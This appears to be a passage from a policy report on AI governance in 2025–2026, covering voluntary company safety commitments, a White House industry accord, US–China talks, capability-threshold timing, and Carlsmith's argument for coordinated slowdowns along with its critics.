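None of these pauses was compulsory. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but that most such measures remain voluntary. A company can therefore weaken its own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to reports that month in Semafor and Transformer.

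Anthropic paused some of its training that summer anyway. So a company may pause without having promised to, at least after an embarrassing incident. But defenders and rival developers can't plan around a pause that nobody has promised, and Anthropic's new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest.

### The White House accord and talks with China

In the one-page White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company promised four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists them as internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

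The accord at first had no detailed timetable, but on 3 December the administration and the companies agreed some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have the directors' committee meet by then. Four months from signature to minimum standards is much quicker than any law in the first table, although the companies have considerable freedom to decide those standards.

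The accord could still gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. If an unaudited AI agent damaged a business's systems, for example, the business could argue in court that careful developers hire auditors.

A federal reporting requirement is also possible. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the group was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Trump announced the group on 4 October, and its deadline is 120 days later, at the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government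 to review advanced models before release.

In September, China and the United States agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said the agreement would not affect competition in AI between the countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An alert channel could give each country earlier warning of the other's accidents, but neither government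 has announced any limit on training.

### How much warning each strategy needs

Governments and companies have three broad strategies for coping with fast AI progress. They can make society more resilient, commit to act when AI reaches a certain level of ability, or slow development.

| Strategy | When it must start | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Often years before the harm | Thousands of organisations | Slow, and hard to coordinate |
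| Ability thresholds | When tests reach a warning level | Each leading developer | Tests wear out, and companies can rewrite their rules |
| Slowing down | Before the dangerous model exists | All leading developers, in more than one country | One developer can refuse |

Building resilience requires the least precise warning. A hospital with working backups is safer whichever AI model an attacker uses. In biology, DNA screening and tracking access to dangerous materials also help against attackers who don't use AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But an organisation that waits for a clear warning may start building these defences too late.

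A threshold commitment depends on how early the threshold is. Suppose an ability keeps doubling at a steady rate. To leave enough time for preparation, the company must set its warning level at:

warning level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If safeguards take 12 months to build and the ability doubles every four months, the company has to start building them when the ability is at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every seven months, the company could wait until about 30% of that level. If the company tests its models only once every four months, then at the faster rate the ability could double again between tests, and the warning level would have to be a sixteenth of the dangerous level.

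OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber ability in February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical", on 1 September. If it had started work on safeguards for Critical models in February, it would have had about seven months. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, with the most powerful cyber abilities restricted. Thresholds like these give time to prepare only if ability grows steadily. If a single bottleneck disappears, a model could pass both levels at the same time.

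### Slowing down deliberately

The most prominent proposal to slow development was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It called for companies to host outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Coordinating the pace is harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

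Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines the idea in detail in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that if safety research needs more time than AI development allows, people must either be able to restrain development or accept the consequences, which he thinks could include human extinction. He wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" now, so they can use them if the evidence gets worse.

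Carlsmith distinguishes between a company that uses up its lead and one that drops out of the race. A developer three months ahead of its rivals can spend up to three months on safety without falling behind. Anthropic's revised policy relies on the same idea. A developer that drops out can share its safety research, but the companies that stay in the race remain as dangerous as before. Carlsmith therefore thinks that restraint usually has to be collective. He is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements. He also thinks it would be reasonable to make a developer prove its safety case to a neutral third party before proceeding, as in commercial flight or nuclear power.

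People often assume that two countries racing to build superintelligence will both keep going whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows with an invented example that this needn't be so. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country rushes ahead and gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, rushing too looks better, because getting there first means a lower risk and a better position afterwards. But suppose the rival holds back. Give a world led by one's own country a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and a world in which neither country dominates a value of s. The expected values are then:

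- Rush alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Hold back together: 0.9 × s

Holding back is better for a country if s is more than about 0.56, meaning that it regards shared power as at least slightly more than half as good as dominance. This makes the situation a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so each will try only if they expect the other to. The numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the risk, since that government will rush regardless.

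Carlsmith also warns that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or help authoritarian countries if only democracies slow down. A badly designed pause could cause a political backlash. It could also let unused improvements build up, so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. That would undo much of the benefit for anyone hoping to use the time to adapt.

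### Objections from the normal-technology camp and the White House

Narayanan and Kapoor reject strict controls on access to AI, mainly as a response to misuse. They compare such controls with nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so a government trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would need ever tighter control over open-weight models, commercial access and eventually research. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the controls.

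They also point out that earlier restrictions on information went badly. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This is a strong argument against trying to stop existing abilities from spreading, but a weaker one against slowing the most advanced training. Carlsmith notes that leading developers depend on huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a bottleneck they can use. Both claims can be true because, as Toner points out, reproducing an ability costs far less than reaching it first. Narayanan and Kapoor still want requirements for transparency and audits, and they think voluntary tests before release could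 give defenders more time if governments ran them well.

The Trump administration objects mainly on grounds of competition and economic growth. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing" to sweeping legislation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into leading AI companies but warns that they could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

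Bessent's argument supports racing only if China would continue while the United States slowed down. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, American developers could slow down for a few months without losing their lead, although open-weight models lag by much less, which suggests that the developers have less room than the chip gap implies. According to Carlsmith's analysis, a government that publicly rules out slowing down also makes its rival less likely to slow down. Even if both governments wanted a pause, each would need a way to check that the other had stopped training, and the alert channel they are discussing would not provide one.
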